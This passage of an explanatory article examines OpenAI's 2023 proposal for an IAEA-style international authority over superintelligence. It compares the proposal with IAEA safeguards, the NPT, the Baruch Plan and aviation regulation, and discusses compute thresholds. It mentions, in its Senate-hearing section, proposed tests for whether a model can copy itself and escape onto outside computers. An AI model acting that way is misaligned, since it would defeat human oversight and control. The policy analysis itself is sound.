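# OpenAI's proposal for an international authority over superintelligence

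## What OpenAI proposed in May 2023

On 22 May 2023 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about how the world should govern AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. Its best-known suggestion is an international authority over the most advanced AI projects, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has promoted civilian nuclear energy since 1957 and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The post carries the names of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, whom IT-Online identified at the time as OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist. They acknowledged Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, Anna Makanju, John Schulman, Helen Toner and Wojciech Zaremba, a group that included two OpenAI co-founders, several of its policy staff and a member of its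 board.

### The terms and the forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most intellectual work about as well as people do. OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) sets a somewhat higher bar, defining AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Altman and his co-authors used "superintelligence" for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", but they offered no test for whether a system had reached that level. The Decoder noted this vagueness in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

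A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. OpenAI was one in May 2023, having released GPT-4 that March. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It comes up often in this debate because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because outsiders can count the specialised chips and meter the large amounts of electricity it requires more easily than they can measure what a model can do.

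OpenAI opened the post by calling it conceivable that within ten years, by 2033, AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It gave no probability or evidence for this forecast. The forecast also stops short of superintelligence, since a system that surpasses experts in most fields might only be AGI under OpenAI's February definition.

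OpenAI then turned to existential risk, meaning the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Most industries acquire their safety rules after accidents, but governments cannot wait for an accident if the first serious one could be unrecoverable. OpenAI named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as other technologies for which this is true. The rest of the plan depends on this premise, and someone who thinks AI accidents will be survivable and instructive has much less reason to want a new international body before the systems exist.

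### Coordination, an authority and safety research

The first of the plan's three parts is coordination among the leading developers, to keep the work safe and help society absorb the results. OpenAI suggested two ways of doing this. Major governments could set up a joint project that would take in many existing efforts. Alternatively, "we" could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. The post does not make clear whether "we" means companies, states or both.

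In a joint government project, a company like OpenAI would presumably stop competing as an independent firm, while under a growth limit it would continue at a regulated speed. In February 2023, OpenAI had suggested that the most advanced efforts might agree to limit growth in the compute they used for new models. The May proposal would instead limit growth in capability, which is closer to what people are worried about but has no agreed unit and cannot be measured directly by an inspector.

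The authors added that individual companies should meet an extremely high standard of responsible conduct, without saying who would hold them to it.

The second part is the authority, which OpenAI proposed in cautious terms, saying the world is "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA". Every project above a set threshold of capability or resources, such as compute, would answer to this body. OpenAI listed the body's powers in a single clause ending in "etc." and did not elaborate on any of them. The middle column below gives an ordinary reading of each phrase.

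| Power, as the post words it | Ordinary reading | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| "inspect systems" | Outsiders examine models, and perhaps the sites where developers train them | Whether inspectors may arrive unannounced or see a model's trained parameters |
| "require audits" | A developer must submit to an independent check against a stated standard | Who carries out the audit and who pays for it |
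| "test for compliance with safety standards" | The authority runs or orders tests that a model has to pass | Which standards apply and who writes them |
| Restrictions on "degrees of deployment" | A developer may release a model only to some users, for some uses, or not at all | Whether the authority can recall a model already on the market |
| Restrictions on "levels of security" | A developer must protect its models against theft to some minimum standard | What that minimum is |

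Every specific power in the list applies to a system that a developer has already built or is about to release. The list does not mention permission to begin training or an order to stop it, although the "etc." could cover both and a limit on yearly growth would constrain training indirectly. Yet in February OpenAI had suggested that independent review before training might one day be important, and had called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. Control over release is enough for a danger that arises only once the public can use a model, but it does much less about a system that could cause harm from inside the company that built it, or one that a thief could copy as soon as training ends.

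OpenAI wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" toward making the authority workable, but claimed only "some hope" that the idea was feasible.

The third part of the plan is the technical work of finding out how to make a superintelligence safe. OpenAI called this an open research question that it and others were working hard on, and gave it only two sentences. The second part depends heavily on this work, because an authority can test for compliance with a safety standard only if somebody knows what a safe system looks like and how to recognise one. By OpenAI's own account, nobody knew this in May 2023. Until that changes, the authority could verify that a developer had followed good procedures, or that a model had not shown certain dangerous abilities in testing, but neither result would establish that a superintelligence was under control.

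### The route, the mandate and the exemption

OpenAI proposed establishing the authority in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt elements of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries would then write the requirements into their own rules. The international body would presumably follow, but the post does not explain how separate national regimes would merge into one, and it gives no date or event that would trigger the move from one stage to the next. A practical advantage of this sequence is that companies could start at once, without a treaty. However, for an indefinite period, the only constraints in force would be ones that developers had chosen for themselves.

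OpenAI proposed a narrow mandate for the agency, which would focus on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI should be allowed to say to individual countries. This removes a large source of conflict, since governments that disagree about speech might still agree that nobody should lose control of a superintelligence. But many serious harms fall between these categories. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid, for example, would cross borders without threatening the species, and OpenAI did not specify in the post whether the agency's mandate would cover it.

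The authors wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below the threshold without this kind of regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, which society already had ways of handling, and that applying the same standards to much weaker technology would dilute attention to the systems that mattered. The authority would therefore not have covered anything on the market in May 2023, including GPT-4, and the proposal would have placed no binding duty on OpenAI or anyone else on the day it was published.

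The post's criteria are slightly inconsistent. The authority would cover projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, but the exemption depends on capability alone. A project that used enormous compute to train a mediocre model would therefore be both covered and exempt, and the post gives no rule for settling such a case.

### Public oversight, and why build it at all

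The authors wrote that the governance of the most powerful systems, and decisions about releasing them, must have strong public oversight. They said people around the world should decide democratically on the outer bounds and default behaviour of AI systems, and each user should have a good deal of control within those bounds. They admitted they did not know how to design a mechanism for making these decisions and said OpenAI planned to experiment. It is unclear how the mechanism would relate to the proposed authority. A worldwide democratic decision on what AI systems may do is also hard to reconcile with the earlier clause that leaves what an AI may say to individual countries.

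OpenAI ended the post with two reasons for building the technology despite taking existential risk seriously. First, it expected AI to lead to a much better world, with large gains in economic growth and quality of life, and it saw early signs of this in education, creative work and personal productivity. Second, it believed that trying to stop superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". It argued that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because the potential gains are so large, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of builders is rising fast, and superintelligence is part of the path technology is already on.

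This second reason creates a problem for the rest of the plan. If worldwide surveillance might not be enough to stop superintelligence, an authority that tracks chips and electricity might not be able to govern it either. OpenAI could reply that a ban has to hold against every actor indefinitely, whereas a regulator that allows projects to go ahead gives large developers a reason to stay in the open and cooperate. That reply is reasonable while there are only a handful of very expensive projects. It gets weaker over time, because the falling costs that make a ban hard to enforce would also push more and smaller projects over any fixed threshold, and the authority would have to find them all.

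### Earlier versions, and the Senate hearing

Much of this was familiar by 2023, and Altman had argued for a good part of it in early 2015, when he ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he described the development of superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he argued that the US government and all others should regulate the technology, and that the United States would need a new agency because its government had lost the trust of the technology industry. Dataconomy covered the second part on 6 March in *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

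Several of the powers OpenAI later proposed resemble ones in that essay. Regulators would search the world for groups that were training a superhuman machine intelligence or already benefiting from one, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain checkpoint, governments could require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, to have a human approve each iteration of self-improving software, and to submit parts of their code to outside review. Altman was not very optimistic that such safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors. He also thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away. He proposed similar rules in every country but no international body.

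*Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, added a proposal for independent audits before release and the view that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. OpenAI also expected that leading developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Again, the document included no common institution to do any of this.

The idea of an international agency came from outside OpenAI. In April 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral researcher at Stanford, argued for one in The Economist in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. Their agency would be global, neutral and non-profit, with support from governments, large companies, universities and civil society. The Decoder reported in *Researchers and Google CEO call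 for global regulation of AI* that they cited the IAEA, which has inspection rights, as one precedent and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises states, as a milder one. Their agency would have a much broader job than the one OpenAI proposed a month later. It would deal with misinformation, election interference, privacy and fairness, as well as the possible design of new toxins. OpenAI would leave much of this to national governments.

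Marcus and Altman met on 16 May 2023, when both testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that Altman told him before the session that he supported an international agency. Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate, but did not expect him to.

Hendrix's (2023) *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing, shows Senator Dick Durbin asking Altman how any international body could get authority over AI companies everywhere. Altman said that the United States should act first but that effective control had to be global, and he cited the IAEA as proof that this was possible. He also said that the United States had leverage through the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors, and its power over the companies concerned. This was the closest he came to explaining how national rules could become international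 ones, and OpenAI's post six days later mentions none of these sources of leverage. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised China, Altman was less committed to an institution, and said that a world organisation was not strictly necessary so long as some set of controls had global effect.

Most of Altman's testimony concerned the United States. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also asked for safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and for audits by independent experts. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for systems approaching AGI, not for current models. In his milder written statement, *Testimony before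 the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration" above a crucial threshold of capabilities and asked policymakers to examine possible intergovernmental oversight. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, would not go even that far. She told the senators that existing agencies should regulate particular uses of AI and that a new one was unnecessary.

Licensing, the centre of Altman's request to the Senate, is missing from the powers in the post. The word occurs there only in the exemption, as one of the burdens that smaller projects should escape, which suggests that the authors still expected licences above the threshold. (Two years later, Fortune (2025) reported, Altman was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down".)

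On 30 May, eight days after the post, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The other signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Roose (2023) put the total at more than 350 in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement contains no policy, and Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, contrasted it with an open letter two months earlier that had demanded a six-month moratorium on next-generation systems. The extinction statement therefore shows that many people in the field shared the premise of OpenAI's 2023 proposal, but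 not that they wanted an international authority.

### What the post leaves open

The 2023 proposal names no member countries and does not specify whether companies could join as well as states, or whether a state with no frontier developer would have a say over those that have one. It also includes no voting rules, so it is unclear whether a majority could block the release of an American or Chinese model against the wishes of its home government. Nor does it cover funding, which would affect the authority's independence, because an agency funded by fees from a few developers is in a weaker position to refuse them than one funded by states.

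The proposal also doesn't specify a legal basis for the authority. A treaty would bind the states that ratified it, whereas companies could leave a body based on voluntary agreements whenever they chose. The penalties would depend on which basis was used, and the proposal named none. At the hearing, Altman accepted that a US agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, but he described no equivalent for a government that turned inspectors away.

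The post gives no value for the threshold. According to Hendrix's transcript, when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman about this on 16 May, Altman said an amount of compute would be the easiest line to draw, though regulators would have to move it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he considered harder to define but more accurate. When pushed for examples, he gave a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

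Those examples fit badly with the post, which reserves the authority for systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". A model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen while remaining far less capable than AGI. The authority might start work within a few years of 2023 if a drafter followed the examples, but following the post might mean waiting for a kind of system that nobody had a test for.

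OpenAI presented all this as initial thinking, and nobody expects a short post to contain a statute. But an agency's strength depends largely on the details the post left out. For most of them, the proposal's only guidance is its comparison with the IAEA. Governments worked out that agency's rules on membership, voting, funding and violations in the 1950s, for a very different technology.

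## How the IAEA works and how far the likeness holds

### Help in return for inspection

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under his plan, the nuclear powers would hand over some of their uranium and other fissile material (material that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb), and an international body would use it for medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Countries that accepted this help would let outsiders check that they weren't using it to make weapons. A conference at UN headquarters approved the IAEA's *Statute* on 23 October 1956, the day the Hungarian uprising began, and the *Statute* came into force on 29 July 1957. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, calls this a tense phase of the Cold War. The agency's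 founding at that time shows that great-power rivalry does not by itself rule out such a body.

The IAEA's first objective under its Statute is to "accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy contributes to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, so far as it can, that its own help serves no military purpose. The authority in OpenAI's 2023 proposal would inspect and restrict, but would have no task of promoting the technology. The only benefit it would offer members is a safer world, which a country would also enjoy if it stayed out and everyone else joined.

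The Statute also settles, for nuclear energy, most of the questions that OpenAI left open for AI. The IAEA's members are states, each with one vote in the General Conference. A 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. It reserves places for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and for the leading country in any region not represented among them. The Board decides most matters by simple majority and the budget by two-thirds, and no country has a veto. Members pay according to a scale modelled on UN dues. An AI agency with the same rules would seat the United States and China, but either could lose a vote about its own companies.

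IAEA membership alone obliges a country to accept very little inspection. Under its Statute, the agency applies safeguards to projects it assists, and to other activities only when the states concerned ask for them. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), part of the NPT Briefing Book, reproduces the 1968 version of the agency's early safeguards system. That system covered particular reactors and shipments, so a country could run one reactor under safeguards and another that inspectors never saw.

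That changed with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to place all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In return it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. The five do not have to sign a comprehensive agreement, but they have offered some civilian facilities of their own choosing for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

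The duty to accept inspection everywhere therefore comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), not from the agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) treats the two separately and argues for an AI version of each. OpenAI's post asked for an agency but did not mention a treaty. Without one, the proposed authority would be able to inspect only what states invited it to inspect, like the IAEA in the 1960s.

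### One safeguards cycle

A state with a comprehensive agreement begins by declaring all its nuclear material and giving the agency the design of every plant that will handle it. The agency and the state then divide each plant into areas where they can measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The operator records the material in each area, and the state reports any changes to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

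About once a year the operator measures everything on site. The accountants can then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant started the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 300 kg and shipped 280 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If the operator finds 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but more likely it is stuck in the pipes or the measurements were imprecise.

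The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. The agency plans its inspections to have a good chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity in time to act. That means within about a month for fresh material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

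The IAEA uses the significant quantity as a goal for detection, and states must declare amounts far below it. Under OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, a project below the threshold would be entirely outside the system.

This method works less well at large plants. A factory that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore put tamper-evident seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits, so that they do not have to remeasure the same material each time. When they return, they compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, check them with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for safeguarded material, but in practice a comprehensive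 agreement limits routine inspections to agreed points within declared facilities.

If inspectors find that a state has broken its commitments, they tell the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off help, ask for the return of material that it or its members supplied, and suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. The Security Council decides on economic sanctions and military force, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states each have a veto there.

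### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors found nothing wrong with the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad where IAEA staff had made regular visits but had routine access only to the buildings Iraq chose to declare.

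The agency's Board responded in May 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol, which extends a comprehensive agreement. A state that adopts it declares much more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The state also lets inspectors visit more locations, often at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to check for traces of undeclared work. Adoption is voluntary, and most NPT members have adopted the protocol.

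In North Korea the IAEA detected the problem early. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's chemists analysed samples and concluded that it had done so more than once. In 1993 North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work, and the Board reported the case to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the programme from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Better inspection would have made little difference, because the inspectors had been right and no government found an acceptable way to act on their findings.

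In Iran's case the problem was delay. An exile group revealed an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. A 2015 agreement gave inspectors unusually close access in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then enriched more uranium and reduced inspectors' access. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, or roughly ten significant quantities. The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so nine days later. That September the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, announced a new agreement that he said would open every Iranian nuclear facility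 to inspection. But The New Region reported that Iran's foreign minister, who had signed the agreement with him, appeared to dispute this.

Watson published *IAEA AI model has already failed* a month after OpenAI's post. These three cases are the worst in the agency's history, though, and a fair judgement has to include the countries that never tried to build nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and North Korea is the only one that built them after accepting comprehensive safeguards. Alliances and export controls probably deserve much of the credit for the lower number, but the agency deserves some.

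One such failure in half a century is a good record by nuclear standards. With superintelligence, a single failure could be fatal if, as OpenAI assumed, the first serious accident might be unrecoverable.

### The powers compared

The table lists the powers in the order they appear in OpenAI's post and ends with the limit on yearly growth, which the new body would have backed.

| Power in the 2023 proposal | What the IAEA can do |
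|---|---|
| Inspect systems | It inspects nuclear material and facilities in states that have agreed to this, and undeclared locations mainly under the Additional Protocol |
| Require audits | Its own inspectors audit accounts of nuclear material, but not how well a company manages its plants |
| Test for compliance with safety standards | It writes standards, which bind only its own operations and those it assists, unless a state asks for more |
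| Restrict deployment | It has no general power here. National regulators license reactors, and the agency can withdraw only its own help |
| Restrict levels of security | It publishes guidance and sends advisers on request. Each state is responsible for protecting its material against theft |
| Back a limit on yearly growth | It has no such power. It does not cap the number of reactors, and its mission is to spread the technology |

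Of the powers OpenAI proposes, only inspection and, in part, audit have a real counterpart at the IAEA. The agency may examine and approve the design of a reactor it helps build, and may require health and safety measures for it. It has no such power over ordinary commercial reactors. An authority that could stop OpenAI from releasing a model would have a power over private companies that the IAEA has never had over the nuclear industry.

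The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons and exempt the five that had the most advanced programmes when the NPT was written. An equivalent arrangement for AI would exempt the United States and China. OpenAI's authority would instead have to start with the leading projects, because only they are above its threshold.

The kind of danger also differs. IAEA safeguards exist to catch a government that secretly turns civilian nuclear material to military use. The main worry in OpenAI's post is a system that its own developers cannot make safe. That is closer to a reactor accident, and international control over reactor safety is weak. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments negotiated after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no inspectors. OpenAI's analogy therefore relies on the IAEA's authority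 over weapons to support a proposal for a problem more like reactor safety.

OpenAI wrote "something like an IAEA", which leaves room for all these differences. But they weaken Altman's argument at the Senate hearing, where he cited the agency as evidence that global control of AI was possible. The IAEA shows that states will accept inspectors for a specific purpose, but it is not evidence that they would let an international body approve their companies' products.

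### Material, firms and the danger itself

Specialists in nuclear policy criticized the comparison within weeks. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the two technologies were too different. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepted that the IAEA looked like a reasonable model at first glance but thought it was a poor guide for AGI. *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Digital Watch's summary of his article, lists among his reasons that AI is intangible and dominated by private companies.

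The objection that AI models are intangible is fundamental because nuclear safeguards rely on accounting for physical material. If someone removes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, the plant has 8 kg less and its accounts no longer balance. Copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so no inventory would show a loss, and a seal on the building would not stop a copy from leaving over a network. OpenAI therefore suggested tracking compute and energy, which are physical, although this monitors the means of producing a model rather than the model itself.

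A threshold is also easier to set for nuclear material, because the critical masses of uranium and plutonium are the same now as in 1957. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing needed to train an AI model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, an AI equivalent of the significant quantity, set correctly in 2023, would be a hundred times too high by 2027.

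Private companies run many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects, so private ownership of AI does not by itself rule out a similar system. The safeguards agreement binds the state, which requires its companies to admit inspectors. A government could require the same of an AI developer. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, pointed out that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies lead in AI and are likely to go on advancing it whatever governments do. States already owned or supervised the nuclear industry when they wrote its rules, but they would first have to establish that control over the AI industry.

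AI had also spread much further than nuclear technology by the time anyone proposed an agency for it. Zaidi and Dafoe noted that nuclear technology operated in only a few places between 1943 and 1951, and that its economic value was unclear. Klyman and Piliero (2024) recalled in *AI and the A-bomb* that ChatGPT had a million users within days and 100 million within months. OpenAI's exemption for weaker models partly addressed this by confining the authority to a few projects. But Ho and colleagues observed that frontier models soon become outdated and widely available, so systems above the exemption's threshold do not stay with a few groups.

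Stewart's main argument was that states built the nuclear regime because they agreed on what the threat was and that it was urgent. He held that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states would need to agree on the problem before they could act together. Zaidi and Dafoe had made a similar point two years earlier, contrasting the visible destruction of two cities with accident risks from AI that can seem subtle or fantastic.

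This is probably right about what governments will sign. But agreement about the danger was not enough in the nuclear case. After August 1945 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, yet the NPT did not take effect for nearly 25 years. The Additional Protocol came 27 years after that, once Iraq had exposed the gap. If OpenAI's ten-year forecast is right, a regime that developed as slowly as the nuclear one did would arrive decades late, even if every government accepted the company's account of the risk now.

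Zaidi and Dafoe added another difference that makes restraint harder with AI. A country that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but they saw no obvious level at which further progress in AI would stop being worth having. A government that agreed to stop advancing would therefore always be giving something up.

RAND examined nuclear energy alongside the internet, genetic engineering and encryption products as comparisons for AI. Encryption software, like AI, can't be tracked through material accounting because anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

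### The Baruch Plan

The plan that most resembles OpenAI's came before the IAEA, and it failed. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan for the State Department that became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They believed inspection alone could not control atomic energy, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the authority would have owned and controlled every dangerous part of the nuclear fuel cycle, beginning with the uranium mines.

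Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented an altered version on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), contains several proposals similar to those in OpenAI's post and Altman's testimony. The authority would manage or own all activities that threatened world security and could "control, inspect, and license" the rest. The line between dangerous and harmless activities would be constantly reviewed and could be moved. Running a dangerous project without a licence would be an international crime, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

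Baruch's plan included two things that OpenAI's proposal left out. The first was a research programme. Baruch wanted his authority to lead the world in atomic science because otherwise it could not recognise misuse or tell dangerous activities from safe ones. OpenAI's authority would have to judge systems that it understood less well than their developers did, and the post has no plan for giving it the expertise it would lack.

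The second was a monopoly on the dangerous work, which makes inspection far simpler. If only the authority may lawfully run an enrichment plant, any other enrichment plant is proof of a violation. An IAEA inspector has a harder job, because the plant is legal and the inspector must work out what its owner intends. The joint government project in the first part of OpenAI's post could become a monopoly like Baruch's. The authority in the second part would supervise several competing developers, so its inspectors would also have to work out what those developers intend.

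The 1946 planners wanted to supply countries with "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not be used in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing was never technically possible, although people believed it was at the time. Baruch himself told the commission that the public seemed to have overestimated it. The exemption for weaker AI models depends on a similar judgement about what people can do with them, and that judgement could be wrong in the same way.

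The Soviet Union answered five days later with the Gromyko Plan, which would have banned atomic weapons, required countries to destroy existing ones within three months, and let each country set its own penalties. In December 1946, ten members voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Observers saw the abstentions as an effective veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin had already committed himself to a bomb, and many American officials did not want to give theirs up. Two other obstacles would face any similar scheme. The first was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have let the Americans learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process with little to lose. The second was that inspection thorough enough to reassure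 the United States would also have shown it what the Soviet Union most wanted to hide. Similarly, an inspector who can study an AI developer's code or trained parameters can also steal them. Ho and colleagues suggested that automated monitoring of large training runs might reduce this problem.

OpenAI's sequence, in which companies and then countries adopt rules separately, postpones the question of which rival opens its facilities first without answering it. Jade Leung, whom OpenAI thanked in its post, had also given input to Zaidi and Dafoe, so at least one person close to the 2023 proposal knew this history. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into this history, because it is a single case and one large shock could have changed the outcome.

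Some later proposals are closer to the 1946 Baruch Plan than to the IAEA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely. It also sets out stages for putting the treaty in place and ways to find existing AI chips and monitor them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares a non-proliferation regime, verified restrictions and an international monopoly. It treats non-proliferation as a possible foundation but questions whether it would work as well for AI as it has for nuclear weapons. It also finds no clear case in which major powers limited a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and so turns to monopoly as the last alternative. However, a monopoly would require the largest concessions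 from the states that would have to approve it, and the major powers failed to agree on one in 1946.

### The case for an aviation model

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported OpenAI's idea soon after the post, but other proposals were less ambitious. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recorded that in the following months others suggested models such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science but has no power over anyone, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Ho and colleagues, including Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, drew on both models. They described four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a governance organisation that would set standards and might monitor compliance, a partnership to share advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research.

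ICAO is the most useful of these precedents for OpenAI's purposes, because it deals with a dangerous technology in private hands. Its member states agree on standards, each state writes them into national law, and each state's own regulator certifies companies. ICAO audits the regulators but does not license airlines or aircraft itself. Ho and colleagues placed this arrangement between self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, and the inspection of data centres, which they considered only partly similar to IAEA safeguards. They expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive.

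Access to other countries makes the system effective. Ho and colleagues wrote that states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. More precisely, ICAO publishes its findings and individual governments decide which foreign airlines to admit, but the incentive is the same, since an airline that cannot land abroad loses business. For AI, they proposed restricting imports of AI from countries that failed certification and making access to advanced models or computing resources depend on participation. These measures would provide a benefit of membership, which OpenAI's post lacks, and would resemble the original nuclear bargain more closely than OpenAI's plan does.

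The aviation model also fits OpenAI's country-by-country route. An international organisation could audit national agencies like the one Altman asked the Senate to create. This would be a smaller step than inspecting companies directly, and it would not require the power to license anything.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that international standards take a long time to write, while AI changes quickly. They thought a small group of leading states might have to deal with urgent risks first, even though this would make it harder to bring in the rest later. Much of what ICAO knows about aviation safety comes from investigating crashes, which are terrible but leave the industry able to learn from them. OpenAI believed that AI regulators might not get that chance.

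Import bans would do little to stop a government from training a superintelligence for its own use, since it might not care about losing export sales. The 1944 convention that created ICAO applies only to civil aircraft and excludes those in military, customs and police service. An AI authority with the same exclusions could not regulate military AI projects, even those far above the threshold.

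## The threshold and the exemption for smaller models

Somebody would have to decide which projects the proposed authority supervised and which were exempt. OpenAI allowed for a threshold based on either capability or "resources like compute", which are very different measures.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which rules apply. Training compute is an input to a model, and anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of training data can calculate it. It doesn't reflect most of what makes one model better or more dangerous than another trained with the same compute, such as the quality of the data, the efficiency of the algorithms and the tools connected to the model after training.

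A capability threshold is a level of tested ability above which rules apply, for example the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without help. Such a threshold is tied much more directly to the danger. But testing reveals only the abilities that testers manage to bring out, and nobody can test a model before it exists.

Neither capability nor compute measures risk, which also depends on who has the model and how well society can defend itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is even less closely tied to risk than capability is, and that regulators need both because they serve different purposes.

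### Counting the operations

The usual rule of thumb for training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or part of a word. When a model predicts the next token in its training text, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

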